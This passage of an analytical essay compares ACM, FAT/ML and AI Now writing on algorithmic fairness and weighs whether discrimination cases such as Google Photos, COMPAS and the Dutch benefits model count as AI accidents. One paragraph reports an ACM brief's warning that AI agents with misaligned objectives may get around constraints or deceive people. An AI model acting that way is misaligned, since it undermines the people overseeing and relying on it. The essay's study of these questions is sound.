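Matthews also considers the ability to inspect and correct one's own data an important kind of transparency. Matthews cites E-Verify, a US government system that checks whether someone may legally work. It does not use AI, but its errors caused legal workers to lose about 130,000 jobs between 2006 and 2016 and delayed their start in another 580,000. In many cases, employers had not let workers challenge or correct the information. The FAT/ML document had explicitly recommended letting people inspect and correct their data, while the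 2017 ACM statement covers this only under the general heading of redress.

### Privacy, safety and autonomy

The statement mentions privacy twice, both times as a reason for keeping information secret. None of its principles requires institutions to protect the personal data they feed into algorithms. FAT/ML had also dropped privacy but said so, whereas USACM gives no explanation. The council had separate committees for privacy and security, so the working group may have considered both subjects those committees' responsibility.

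The words "safety" and "autonomous" are missing too, as are "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". The last two matter little, since USACM defines an algorithm broadly enough to include any program. But the harms it describes come from biased or mistaken decisions about people. If a hospital used software to control a drug pump, following the principles would mean validating the software and keeping records. That would help, but the principles don't call for an emergency stop or a nurse who could take over.

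The ACM statement does not discuss systems that pursue goals, resist correction or become more capable than people. The omission is unsurprising in a two-page text on decisions about loans and jobs, and it is weak evidence of what the council's members thought of long-term risk.

### How ACM revised its principles

ACM corrected several of these omissions over the next eight years. Its revised 2018 code of ethics called for "extraordinary" care over the risks of machine learning, as Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* reported. Under the code, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its owners should reassess them frequently while it is in use.

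*Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022), the full successor to the 2017 statement, was published in October 2022 and set out nine principles over six pages. Garfinkel, who had worked on the first version, contributed to the Statement and helped fill the gaps in the earlier one.

The largest change is a new first principle, legitimacy and competency. Before building a system, designers need authorisation, knowledge of the field and a scientific basis for what it is supposed to do. The people it affects should also regard it as legitimate. According to a footnote, projects with no clear scientific basis, such as inferring personality from photographs of faces, should not be deployed. Baeza-Yates and Matthews also want organisations to specify when they would suspend or terminate a system that has gone wrong.

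A proposal to sort systems by impact addresses safety. It would hold systems that put human life at risk, or that affect hiring, housing or credit, to higher standards of transparency. An independent party should verify systems that critically affect life and well-being, and people should step in when a system reports low confidence in its output. A few months later, ACM (2023) warned in a bulletin that algorithms in complex systems could threaten "even life itself", and that systems could be made safer but not perfectly safe.

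The 2022 text is also stricter about secrecy. It repeats the old reasons for restricting access to data, but adds that companies should not use them to limit outside scrutiny or avoid fixing errors. Privacy appears in the title of a principle for the first time, together with security, but the principle is mostly about malicious outsiders, so it gives little protection against a company that misuses its own customers' data.

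The 2022 statement still has no separate principle for fairness, but its stated purpose now includes it: "fair, accurate, and beneficial" decision-making. Baeza-Yates and Matthews call minimising harm, especially discriminatory harm, a core value of ethics. They want organisations to use impact assessments to find such harm and then mitigate it, so the employer in the hiring example would have to address the 40%. They also advise learning from people's actual performance where possible, rather than from past decisions, which may have been discriminatory. As in 2017, they only encourage explanation.

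ACM followed with principles for generative AI in June 2023. ACM SIGAI's *GenAI* (2023) quotes their warning of "significant or even catastrophic harm" and their view that existing ways of preventing it will probably not be enough. Four of the principles cover limits on use, ownership, control over personal data and the correction of errors, and the rest adapt or repeat principles from 2022. The principle on personal data fills much of the gap that the 2022 text had left.

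Loss of control was the last major omission, and ACM's European committee took it up in October 2025 in a policy brief on AI agents. *Systemic Risks Associated with Agentic AI* (Bellogín, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents with "misaligned or poorly specified objectives" may take dangerous shortcuts, get around constraints or deceive people. *Concrete Problems* had made a similar point about wrong objective functions nine years earlier. Two of the brief's seven co-authors, Gerhard Schimpf and Gürkan Solmaz, had also commented on the 2022 principles. In ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025), Schimpf said that 15 years earlier, people would have dismissed the idea that AI might move beyond human control as science fiction.

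In their brief, Bellogín and colleagues want European lawmakers to amend the EU's AI Act so that oversight continues while an agent is running, rather than focusing on the product as first sold. ACM's principles for designers do not yet reflect this approach. In the 2022 text, ACM tells organisations to decide when to switch a system off and assumes that they will be able to.

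## The AI Now reports of 2016 and 2017

The second AI Now report, published nine months after the 2017 ACM statement, called for an end to the use of some algorithms, which neither the ACM statement nor the FAT/ML principles had done. The two AI Now reports also cover much more than biased decisions, including wages, medical care and, in the 2017 report, the use of AI by authoritarian governments.

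### The White House symposium

The symposium behind the first report took place at New York University on 7 July 2016. Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Meredith Whittaker, founder of Google's Open Research group, chaired it. The university's Information Law Institute ran it with the White House offices for science policy and economic policy. According to the AI Now Institute, experts received background papers on each topic, spent the day in a closed workshop, then joined a free public event in the evening.

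The first AI Now symposium was one of a series of meetings that fed into a White House report on the future of AI. *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016) lists workshops in Seattle, Pittsburgh, Washington and New York between May and July. The Pittsburgh workshop covered safety and control, and was held a week after Amodei and his co-authors released *Concrete Problems*. The White House had therefore already assigned safety and social effects to separate meetings, which probably explains some of what the first AI Now report left out.

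The New York meeting covered inequality, labour, healthcare and ethics. Crawford called these "the structural issues of the present", according to NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016). She asked who would benefit from AI systems, who would decide how they work and who would face the risks. These questions apply even when a system works as its designers intended.

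Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, spoke about jobs in *Is This Time Different?* (Furman, 2016). He said optimists pointed out that people had feared machines for centuries and had always found new work, while others thought AI was different. He was more worried that AI would be the same as the technology of recent decades, when many workers kept their jobs only by accepting lower wages.

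### What the 2016 report recommended

Crawford, Whittaker and four co-authors published their report that September. One of the four was Solon Barocas, according to Crawford's list of publications, so he worked on the report and the FAT/ML principles in the same months. The report looks about ten years ahead and keeps the symposium's four themes.

The 2016 report raised concerns about biased data and about how few organisations had the resources to build AI. Its section on labour covered software that hires, schedules and monitors workers, as well as jobs that machines might take over. A background paper for the symposium added that AI needs "human caretakers". Campolo and colleagues later gave examples, such as the people who repair data centres and the moderators who check the output of image-recognition software. The 2016 report also covered diagnostic software, the patient data it learns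 from, and the ethical question of who is responsible for a decision when a professional relies on a machine.

The report makes eight recommendations. Most of them don't specify who should act, so the grouping below is partly a matter of interpretation.

| Who would have to act | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Governments | Update the rules on fair labour for workplaces that software helps to manage, and study other ways of distributing income and retraining people |
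| Governments | Make clear that US laws on computer fraud and copyright do not forbid research into the fairness of AI systems |
| Research funders | Support research on measuring accuracy and fairness, telling people about automated decisions and letting them contest mistakes |
| Research funders and regulators | Develop methods for assessing the social and economic effects of AI, and use them in enforcement |
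| Organisations that build AI | Give more people access to data, computing power and training |
| Organisations that build AI | Design systems together with the communities they will affect |
| Organisations that build AI | Employ a more diverse range of people and academic disciplines |
| Professional societies and universities | Update codes of ethics, including those for doctors, and teach ethics and civil rights to computer science students |

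The recommendation on computer fraud addresses a legal risk for auditors. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a job site shows better-paid work to men. She can create matching male and female profiles and compare the results, but fake profiles usually violate the site's terms of use, and a prosecutor could argue that violating them is a crime. The FAT/ML group had asked companies to write terms that permit such audits. Crawford and her co-authors wanted the law to protect the researcher even if the company had not agreed to the audit.

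The report simply puts lethal autonomous weapons outside its scope, but it criticizes the attention paid to superintelligence. Crawford and her co-authors argue that talk of superintelligence, or of a "singularity" at which machines surpass people, has drawn attention away from the AI systems already in use. They considered this focus part of the problem, whereas Amodei and his co-authors had left fairness to other people but praised their work.

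### Two kinds of biased data

The 2016 report distinguishes two ways data can be biased. The data may misrepresent reality because someone took poor measurements or left people out, or it may accurately record a reality that is unequal.

In the New York Times that June, Crawford had given an example of misrepresentation. If developers train a system on photographs of people who are overwhelmingly white, it will have more trouble recognising nonwhite faces. The developers can fix this, at least in principle, by collecting more photographs of nonwhite people.

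Collecting more data does not correct a model's bias when the data accurately reflect an unequal reality. Suppose a company in an industry that has systematically promoted men over women has 500 men and 500 women who are equally good at their jobs, and has promoted 200 of the men and 100 of the women. A model trained on these records will predict promotion for 40% of men and 20% of women, and both predictions will be accurate. Records from another 10,000 employees would only make the estimates of these unfair rates more precise. Someone has to decide that past promotions are the wrong thing to predict, or change how the company promotes people.

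Crawford and her co-authors thought that better data collection could reduce the first kind of bias, while the second raised political questions. The distinction is useful because it separates problems that developers can solve themselves from those they can't. But some data is hard to classify, because whether it misrepresents reality depends on what the developer uses it to measure. Arrest records, for example, accurately show who was arrested but are a poor measure of crime, since police catch a larger share of the offences committed in neighbourhoods they patrol more heavily.

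In their 2017 report, Campolo and colleagues describe a study of what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used the crime-prediction program PredPol. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit, found that the program would have recommended sending more officers to neighbourhoods of colour, reinforcing racially biased policing. The resulting arrests would presumably have become new training data.

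### Were fears of superintelligence a distraction?

Crawford's New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, appeared less than two weeks before the symposium. In it, she complained that warnings about superintelligence had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences". Her main evidence that AI was already causing harm was ProPublica's investigation of software that predicts whether defendants will commit further crimes. The software wrongly labeled black defendants as high risk at twice the rate of white defendants, who were twice as likely to be wrongly labeled as low risk. The company that made it kept the formula secret, so nobody outside the company could explain the difference.

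In the closing passage, which Boing Boing reposted, Crawford suggested why the public debate had focused on other dangers. She wrote that its loudest voices were affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat might be "an artificially intelligent apex predator". People who already faced bias had more immediate threats.

This is a weak argument about whether superintelligence is dangerous, because a danger can be real no matter who points it out. It is more persuasive as an argument about priorities, because people who have never had software keep them in jail are less likely to put that problem first. The January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico had no session on it.

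In October, Crawford repeated the argument in the journal *Nature* with the law professor Ryan Calo, a signatory of the 2015 open letter. They argued that fears about the future effects of AI were distracting researchers from the real risks of systems already in use. Hospitals and courts were using such systems, but there was no agreed way to assess their lasting effects on people. Crawford and Calo proposed a "social-systems analysis", which would consider the effects on everyone involved at every stage, from the first idea to regulation.

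One of their examples was a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It wrongly rated patients with asthma as low risk because the hospital had always sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. If doctors had followed the model and sent these patients home, some might have died. The mistake is hard to find in the data alone, but someone who knew how the hospital treated these patients could have explained it quickly.

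The example also complicates the claim of distraction. Predicting the wrong thing from misleading records, and causing physical harm as a result, is close to the kind of failure that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" examined. Research on that kind of failure would not have taken attention away from hospitals.

Baum replied to Crawford that the same research could serve both sides. Dafoe and Russell's argument against Etzioni also applies here. If the effects of a superintelligent system might be irreversible, people cannot wait for the harm to begin before they study it. Crawford's point that some harms have already begun does not refute this argument, which also gives no reason to neglect people already treated unfairly by software.

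Nobody in this exchange offered much evidence on whether one concern took resources from the other. Elon Musk gave $10 million for the Future of Life Institute's grants out of fear of dangerous AI, and he probably would not otherwise have spent it on the problem of biased sentencing software. It is more plausible that the two concerns competed for newspaper coverage, since newspapers had illustrated their stories about a mild open letter with the Terminator. They may also have competed for the time of officials and well-known AI researchers, who can attend only a limited number of conferences.

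### The 2017 report and "black box" systems

The second report, which had support from the MacArthur Foundation, came out on 18 October 2017, shortly before AI Now's official launch as an institute. Its themes were labour and automation, bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, and ethics and governance. Healthcare no longer had a theme of its own and appeared mostly under bias and privacy. Campolo and colleagues also used a broader definition of AI that included older, rule-based software. They made ten recommendations:

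1. Public agencies in high-stakes areas, including courts, hospitals, schools and welfare offices, should stop using "black box" systems.
2. Companies should test systems for bias and errors before release, and publish their methods and results.
3. Companies should keep monitoring systems after release, across different communities.
4. Researchers and policymakers should pay more attention to AI that manages and monitors workers.
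5. The field should develop standards for tracking where training data comes from and how people use it.
6. Research on bias should go beyond a narrowly technical approach.
7. The field urgently needs strong standards for auditing systems in real use.
8. Companies, universities and conferences should release figures on the participation of women and minorities in AI.
9. AI companies should hire experts from outside computer science and give them the power to make decisions.
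10. Ethical codes should come with strong oversight and accountability.

Several of these recommendations resemble the ACM principles on testing, data provenance and audits, but the first goes further. Campolo and colleagues define a "black box" by the absence of checks, rather than in the usual sense of a system whose workings nobody can understand. Their recommendation covers unreviewed or unvalidated models, whether an agency built them or licensed them from a company, and calls for outsiders to be able, at a minimum, to audit, test and review them. A ten-line formula that a vendor keeps secret would therefore count as a black box, while a complicated neural network might be acceptable if the public could examine it thoroughly.

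The press release was stricter. In it, the AI Now Institute (2017) called on agencies to stop using such systems "immediately" and added that standard methods for testing them did not yet exist. Whittaker wanted the ban to last "until we have methods for ensuring basic safety and fairness". No system can pass a test that doesn't exist, so her version amounts to a moratorium on nearly all such software in courts, hospitals, schools and welfare offices. The report's recommendation is easier to satisfy, because an agency could keep its software by opening it to public review.

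Campolo and colleagues rest their case against black boxes mainly on due process, not accuracy. A defendant should be able to challenge the grounds for a decision to keep her in jail, and she can't challenge a secret score. This holds even if the score is more accurate than the judge. But a court without software must rely on its judges, whose reasoning can also be hidden and biased, and Campolo and colleagues write that AI systems can, at their best, reduce people's conscious and unconscious biases. Their argument therefore gives agencies a good reason to open their systems to review, but not necessarily to prefer an unaided judge to software that has passed review.

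The recommendation applies only to public agencies. A bank or an employer could keep using a black box, subject to the weaker advice on testing and monitoring.

### Software as a manager

The priorities paper had included questions about which jobs machines would take over and what would happen to wages. The 2017 report also covers this research, citing an estimate by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that robots eliminated between 360,000 and 670,000 American jobs from 1990 to 2007. But Campolo and colleagues were more concerned that researchers had neglected workers who keep their jobs and are managed by software.

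Their main example is Uber. Drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a ride and could not see the passenger's destination, so they risked accepting short, unprofitable trips. The company also knew that taxi drivers tend to set an earnings target and go home once they reach it. When it wanted more cars on the road, it messaged drivers that they were close to a target. Drivers didn't know they were part of an experiment until a newspaper described it.

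In this case the software was doing what Uber wanted, and the drivers' complaint was about the company's power over them. More accurate predictions of when a driver will give up would increase that power. Campolo and colleagues therefore suggest that unions and individual workers help design such systems and have a say in whether employers monitor workers at all. Neither the FAT/ML principles nor the ACM statement mentions collective bargaining.

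### Why a technical fix for fairness is not enough

Campolo and colleagues warn that a one-time technical "fix" for fairness may oversimplify society. One difficulty is mathematical, and they cite work by the criminologist Richard Berk and others on what happens when two groups have different *base rates*, meaning different shares of people with the outcome the software predicts.

Suppose a court uses software to flag defendants who are likely to be arrested again. It scores 100 people from each of two groups.

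| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and arrested again | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged but not arrested again | 10 | 4 |
| Correct flags | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| False negative rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 20 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 80 = 5% |

Flagged people are equally likely to be arrested again in both groups, and the software misses the same percentage of people who are arrested again in each. But among people who are not arrested again, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in the other group. The court could require a higher score before flagging someone from group A, but the software would then miss more people in that group who are arrested again. If groups have different base rates of rearrest, a useful tool that sometimes flags people wrongly cannot make all three percentages equal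 across them. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters most, and Campolo and colleagues regard that as a judgement about how society should work.

The base rates may also be misleading. If police arrest people from group A more readily for the same behaviour, part of the gap between 50 and 20 comes from policing. Adjusting the software won't reveal how large that part is. Finding out requires studying the police, which is why the report calls for research by social scientists and other experts as well as programmers.

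Campolo and colleagues also point out that unfairness can be profitable. A lender that learns from past loans may find subtle signs of risk, make more money and deny credit to people in precarious situations. Such a lender has little reason to adopt a technical fix even if one exists.

Technical work is still useful despite this criticism. It took mathematics to show that measures of fairness conflict. Campolo and colleagues call attempts to build fairness into training "hopeful developments" and praise the FAT/ML conferences for their technical research, but they object to treating a constraint on the software as a complete solution.

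### Registries, police and weapons

The theme of rights and liberties was new in 2017. Donald Trump had won the US presidency since the first symposium, and Campolo and colleagues asked how populist and authoritarian governments might use AI against minorities and opponents.

Campolo and colleagues start with a much older computer system, the Book of Life. From 1967 to 1983, IBM helped the South African government classify its population by race in this register, which the government used to move people into segregated neighbourhoods. The register had constant technical problems and the government eventually abandoned it, but it still made race a basis for government. They quote the historians Paul Edwards and Gabrielle Hecht, who argue that such projects can "work" politically without achieving their technical goals.

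The Book of Life doesn't fit the earlier documents well. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as a result the designer did not intend, and the FAT/ML and ACM documents mostly address organisations that want to make acceptable decisions. Explaining and auditing the Book of Life, or reducing its error rate, would not have made it acceptable.

The modern examples include a case-management platform that Palantir, a data-analysis company, built for US immigration officers. It was due to combine records of a person's schooling, family, job, phone use and home address. In another example, the police supplier Axon, formerly Taser, had collected 5.2 petabytes of data and hoped to use AI to analyse its body-camera footage. Campolo and colleagues worry that software that looks for "suspicious activity" depends on subjective assumptions about who counts as suspicious.

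The AI Now 2017 Report discusses weapons, which the 2016 report had excluded. It starts with a robot police officer that had recently gone on duty in Dubai, and raises the question of what would happen if such robots were armed. It draws on the philosopher Peter Asaro, who asks how an armed robot would recognise a threat or a gesture of cooperation, especially from people in vulnerable groups.

On military weapons, Campolo and colleagues cite Heather Roff, whom the priorities paper had also cited on the subject. Roff argues that fully autonomous weapons would violate the laws of war, which require human judgement about the proportionate use of force. She adds that commanders may not be able to predict how a weapon that learns will behave in battle. This second point is as much about safety as about law, and it is one of the few places where the AI Now report and a safety agenda address the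 same problem.

### The ethics chapter and safety research

The report limits its scope most explicitly in the last chapter. Campolo and colleagues distinguish *machine ethics*, which concerns the ethics of AI systems themselves, from the *ethics of AI*, which concerns the effects of those systems and the choices of the people who design and use them. Their example of machine ethics is Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. They write that they are "mostly concerned" with the ethics of AI.

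That choice sets aside much of what Russell, Dewey and Tegmark asked about. Campolo and colleagues acknowledge important questions about how machines can recognise values, roughly the problem of value learning, but do not pursue them. They return instead to the question of whose values and interests AI systems reflect.

Most of the chapter is about ethical codes and why they tend to fail. Nobody tracked whether companies followed the codes, which placed too much responsibility on individual developers and users. Companies could also adopt ethical language as marketing. Campolo and colleagues apply these criticisms to recent efforts by several organisations, including ACM and the Future of Life Institute, whose Asilomar AI Principles had appeared earlier that year. Some of the Asilomar principles deal with superintelligence, but the chapter treats the whole set as another voluntary code.

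The chapter does not discuss technical safety research. Two footnotes near the end come closest. One cites a collection of essays edited by the philosopher Vincent Müller to support a passing remark about disagreement over the risks of AI. The other cites a paper by Federico Pistono and Roman Yampolskiy on how someone might create a malevolent AI, but the sentence it supports is about research that benefits a few people at the expense of many.

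A report with 191 footnotes could have included a paragraph on safety research, and these two citations show that its authors had come across some of the literature on dangerous AI. They therefore probably left safety research out because they thought other topics mattered more. In the press release, Whittaker said that discussions of AI risk tend "to focus on the distant future". That was a poor description of *Concrete Problems*, which suggested experiments that researchers could already run on speech recognisers and simple learning agents.

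The same press release does list "safety and critical infrastructure" as one of the AI Now Institute's four areas of work, alongside labour, bias and rights. The report it announced had a chapter on each of the other three areas but none on safety.

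## Does algorithmic discrimination count as an AI accident?

Some algorithmic discrimination counts as an accident under the 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues, and some does not. They defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design. Four well-known cases differ in whether they meet these three conditions.

| Case | Unintended? | Harmful? | Poor design? |
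|---|---|---|---|
| Google Photos | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US healthcare algorithm | Yes, if the aim was to help the sickest patients | Yes | Yes, on the same assumption |
| COMPAS risk scores | Probably, until critics published the error rates | Yes, for people it wrongly rated as risky | Disputed |
| Dutch childcare benefits model | Partly: officials chose nationality as an input | Yes | Yes by the law's standard, unclear by the designers' own |

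### Google Photos

Google released its Photos app in May 2015. Within a couple of months the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". A Google spokeswoman told the BBC that the company was "appalled" (*Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*). Nobody has suggested that Google wanted this result.

The harm is clear too, but the usual measures of accuracy don't capture it. In May the same app had been tagging pictures of dogs as horses. A test that simply counts wrong labels would count the two mistakes equally, since both assign the wrong species. But the mislabeling of people repeated an old racist insult, and a designer needs to know that history to recognize it as the worse error.

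The evidence of poor design comes from two former Google employees interviewed for The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023). They said the company had put too few photographs of Black people in the training data and had not asked enough employees to test the feature before release. In posts at the time, reproduced in Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces*, Google executive Yonatan Zunger wrote that in some photographs the system had failed to detect a face at all.

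Amodei had called this case an accident in his conversation with Baum, and he was right by his own definition. *Concrete Problems* lists "poorly curated training data" as one of the causes.

Google's main remedy was to block the label. The app still could not find gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys when the New York Times tested it eight years later, and Google said that the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Blocking a label does not repair the classifier, however. Google's Nest security camera later mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, and the company fixed the fault before releasing the feature. Similar testing could probably have caught the problem in the app.

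### A healthcare algorithm that predicted costs

Many US hospitals and insurers offer extra help to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so they use software to find the patients who need it most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one of the most widely used programs. By industry estimates, health systems apply programs of this type to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

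Unlike most researchers who study commercial algorithms, Obermeyer's team had access to the risk scores, the medical records and the quantity that the program was built to predict. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. They grouped patients by risk score and used the number of chronic conditions and medical test results to compare how ill the Black and white patients in each group were.

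Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the program automatically put patients forward for extra help, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses.

The program predicted the cost of each patient's care without using race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, because Black patients had less access to care. Treatment that people cannot get is "by definition, cheaper", as Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus write in an article in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

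Suppose two patients have the same four chronic conditions. One sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $10,000 a year. The other can't take time off work for appointments, so his costs $6,000. A program that predicts both costs perfectly will rank her above him. More data would not help, because the mistake is predicting cost instead of illness. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a later analysis of the same program, uses the term *label bias* for this kind of mismatch.

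Amodei and colleagues had described this type of error. Their first category of accidents covers objectives that lead to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". The cost of care was a proxy for need, much as the amount of dirt collected was a proxy for a clean floor.

Obermeyer's team calculated that correcting the error would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they tried a new target that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that this removed more than four-fifths of the bias by one measure.

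The manufacturer's cooperation suggests it had not wanted the disparity. Still, whether this was an accident depends on what the designers were trying to do. Predicting costs was a mistake if they wanted to find the sickest patients, but if an insurer mainly wanted to find the patients who would cost it most, the program did what the insurer asked. The 2016 definition refers to the task a designer "had in mind", but outsiders can't easily check that, and a manufacturer, a hospital and an insurer may each have intended a different task.

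### COMPAS and conflicting measures of fairness

COMPAS, a program made by the company Northpointe, scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. ProPublica investigated it in *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016, which Crawford cited in her attack on fears of superintelligence. The reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had reoffended within two years.

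| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a medium or high score | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Reoffended, but had a low score | 28.0% | 47.7% |

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. Of the defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. A given score therefore meant roughly the same thing for both groups, which is what a judge would want to know.

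Both sides had their numbers right, but they used different measures of fairness, and in most real situations no program can satisfy both. The AI Now report described this conflict between base rates in 2017, and a worked example shows where it comes from.

Suppose 50% of the 1,000 defendants in group A will reoffend, and 30% of the 1,000 in group B. In both groups, 70% of the people the program flags go on to reoffend, and it flags 70% of those who reoffend.

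| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged, and will reoffend | 350 | 210 |
| All flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged, but will not reoffend | 150 | 90 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 150 of 500 = 30% | 90 of 700 = 13% |

Among people who will never reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely as those in group B to be flagged, even though nobody rigged the program. Group A has more reoffenders, so the program makes more correct flags there. It also makes more wrong ones, because 30 of every 100 flags are wrong. Those wrong flags fall on a smaller number of people, because group A has fewer members who will not reoffend.

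In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova expressed this relationship as a formula. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, V the share of flagged people who reoffend, and T the share of reoffenders whom the program flags:

> false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × T

If V and T are the same for both groups but p is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless the program's flags are never wrong or it flags no reoffenders. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Mullainathan later co-wrote the healthcare study.

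Better prediction helps, but it does not remove the conflict. If both 70% figures rose to 90%, the program would wrongly flag 10% of the non-reoffenders in group A and about 4% in group B. Far fewer people would suffer from its mistakes, but the ratio of the two rates would still be 7 to 3.

A court could require equal false positive rates and give up something else. It could make the program worse for group B until 30% of non-reoffenders there are wrongly flagged too, which would raise their number from 90 to 210 and help nobody in group A. Or it could have the program flag fewer people in group A. To lower the rate there to 13% with flags still correct 70% of the time, the program could flag only 150 of the 500 reoffenders instead of 350. Neither version is the obvious choice for a competent engineer. Choosing between them means deciding how much a wrongful detention matters compared with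 a crime the court might have prevented.

So a gap like the one ProPublica found can appear without any design error, though this does not prove that COMPAS was well designed. The real figures differ from the example in that COMPAS gave a medium or high score to 72% of the black defendants who reoffended but only 52% of the white ones. That difference can also arise without a mistake, since a single cut-off will catch more people, rightly and wrongly, in a group where high scores are more common.

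A more serious doubt is that arrests are an imperfect proxy for crime, so the program may have the same kind of fault as the healthcare algorithm. Obermeyer's team could replace cost with a count of illnesses, which hospitals already recorded, but nobody has a record of the crimes that did not lead to an arrest.

It is also hard to say whether the unequal errors were unintended. Northpointe presumably did not set out to produce them, but after July 2016 the company knew about them and defended the scores as fair. If "unintended" means "unexpected", as it does in one of the two wordings in *Concrete Problems*, then the same code could cause accidents in 2015 but not in 2017.

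### Nationality in the Dutch benefits model

The Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefits by how likely they were to contain mistakes or fraud, and officials then checked those with the highest scores. In 2020 the country's data protection authority reported that the model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and that using this was unlawful and discriminatory.

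The model was part of a much larger scandal. The tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and made many of them repay their entire benefit over a missing signature or a small error. Some lost their homes. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

The harm was severe, although the model did not cause all of it. The harshest part, the demand for full repayment, came from the way officials and judges applied the law. The model affected who came under suspicion. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the officials who checked a high-scoring application received no explanation of its score, so they had little basis for disagreeing with it.

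Whether the discrimination was unintended depends on which behaviour one means. Presumably nobody at the tax authority wanted to ruin honest families. But someone designed the model to use people's nationality, and such a model can be expected to treat citizens and non-citizens differently.

The tax authority had some reason to consider nationality, because parents without Dutch nationality qualified for the benefit only if they were living in the country lawfully. But it could have checked their residence status instead, and a foreign parent with a valid permit was just as entitled to the benefit as a Dutch one.

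The condition of poor design is also hard to apply here. The model was badly designed by the standard of anti-discrimination law, but not necessarily by that of its designers, who wanted to find incorrect applications. If non-citizens had made more mistakes on the forms in the past, perhaps because the forms were in Dutch, using nationality would have made the predictions more accurate. An engineer who looked only at accuracy would have had a reason to keep it as an input.

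### Discrimination as a technical fault

One view is that discrimination fits the categories safety researchers already use. The first two cases support this view well. Google Photos had too little of the right data, and the healthcare program had the wrong objective. These descriptions are useful because they point to a remedy. Collecting more hospital records would not have helped the healthcare program, and changing the objective would have helped Google Photos little.

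COMPAS and the Dutch model fit less easily, but a defender of this position can stretch the idea of a wrong objective to cover them. *Concrete Problems* says that a designer who tells a robot to "perform task X" should have specified something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". Equal treatment could be one of those constraints. On this view, the Dutch designers should have told the model to find incorrect applications without treating foreigners as suspects, and their failure to do so was an error like the one that breaks the vase.

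This works as advice to engineers, but as a way of classifying harm it changes the standard. Breaking the vase is an accident because the designer cared about the vase but forgot to mention it. If she had not cared about it, the breakage would not count as an accident. Similarly, the accident frame fits the Dutch case if the officials cared about equal treatment but overlooked it, and does not fit if they did not care enough. One can avoid guessing at their motives by asking what the law required of them, but the test is then whether the system broke the law, regardless of what its designer intended.

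The COMPAS arithmetic raises a different problem, because an engineer cannot satisfy every reasonable measure of fairness at once. Until someone decides which measure to give up, there is no correct objective, so the engineer cannot have chosen the wrong one.

### Choices and power

Raji and Dobbe go further in their objection from the Netflix case, arguing that companies may knowingly harm people with less power. They want safety research to examine a system's effects on everyone it touches, not only whether it does what its designers intended.

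None of the main cases is about discrimination, so the argument needs testing on other examples. The argument fits the Dutch model well. The tax authority decided what counted as a sign of risk, and the parents had no say in this and mostly did not know about it. The Dutch case also resembles the Tesla case, in which a car on autopilot hit a lorry in Florida in 2016. The driver could have overridden the system, but he had come to rely on it too heavily, and investigators blamed the car's weak method of keeping drivers engaged. Dutch officials could likewise overrule a score, but they could not see what it was based on.

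The argument is weaker for Google Photos, because no one gained from the mislabelling and it embarrassed a powerful company. But it may be better to look at several cases together. The New York Times also mentions HP webcams that could not detect some people with dark skin, and a lawsuit alleging that the Apple Watch read blood oxygen less accurately on darker skin. Each could be an honest mistake. If the mistakes keep affecting the same people, it is reasonable to ask who tests the products and whose complaints would have delayed a launch. The accident frame explains well why one classifier failed, but it gives no reason to expect a pattern in the failures.

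Raji and Dobbe also point out that building a system can do harm before anyone uses it. Face recognition needs millions of faces, and companies often collect them without permission. This complicates the obvious remedy for cases like Google Photos, which is to add more people with dark skin to the data. When Google tried this in 2019 to improve a face-recognition feature, its contractors reportedly targeted homeless people and students for face scans, which Google executives called "very disturbing".

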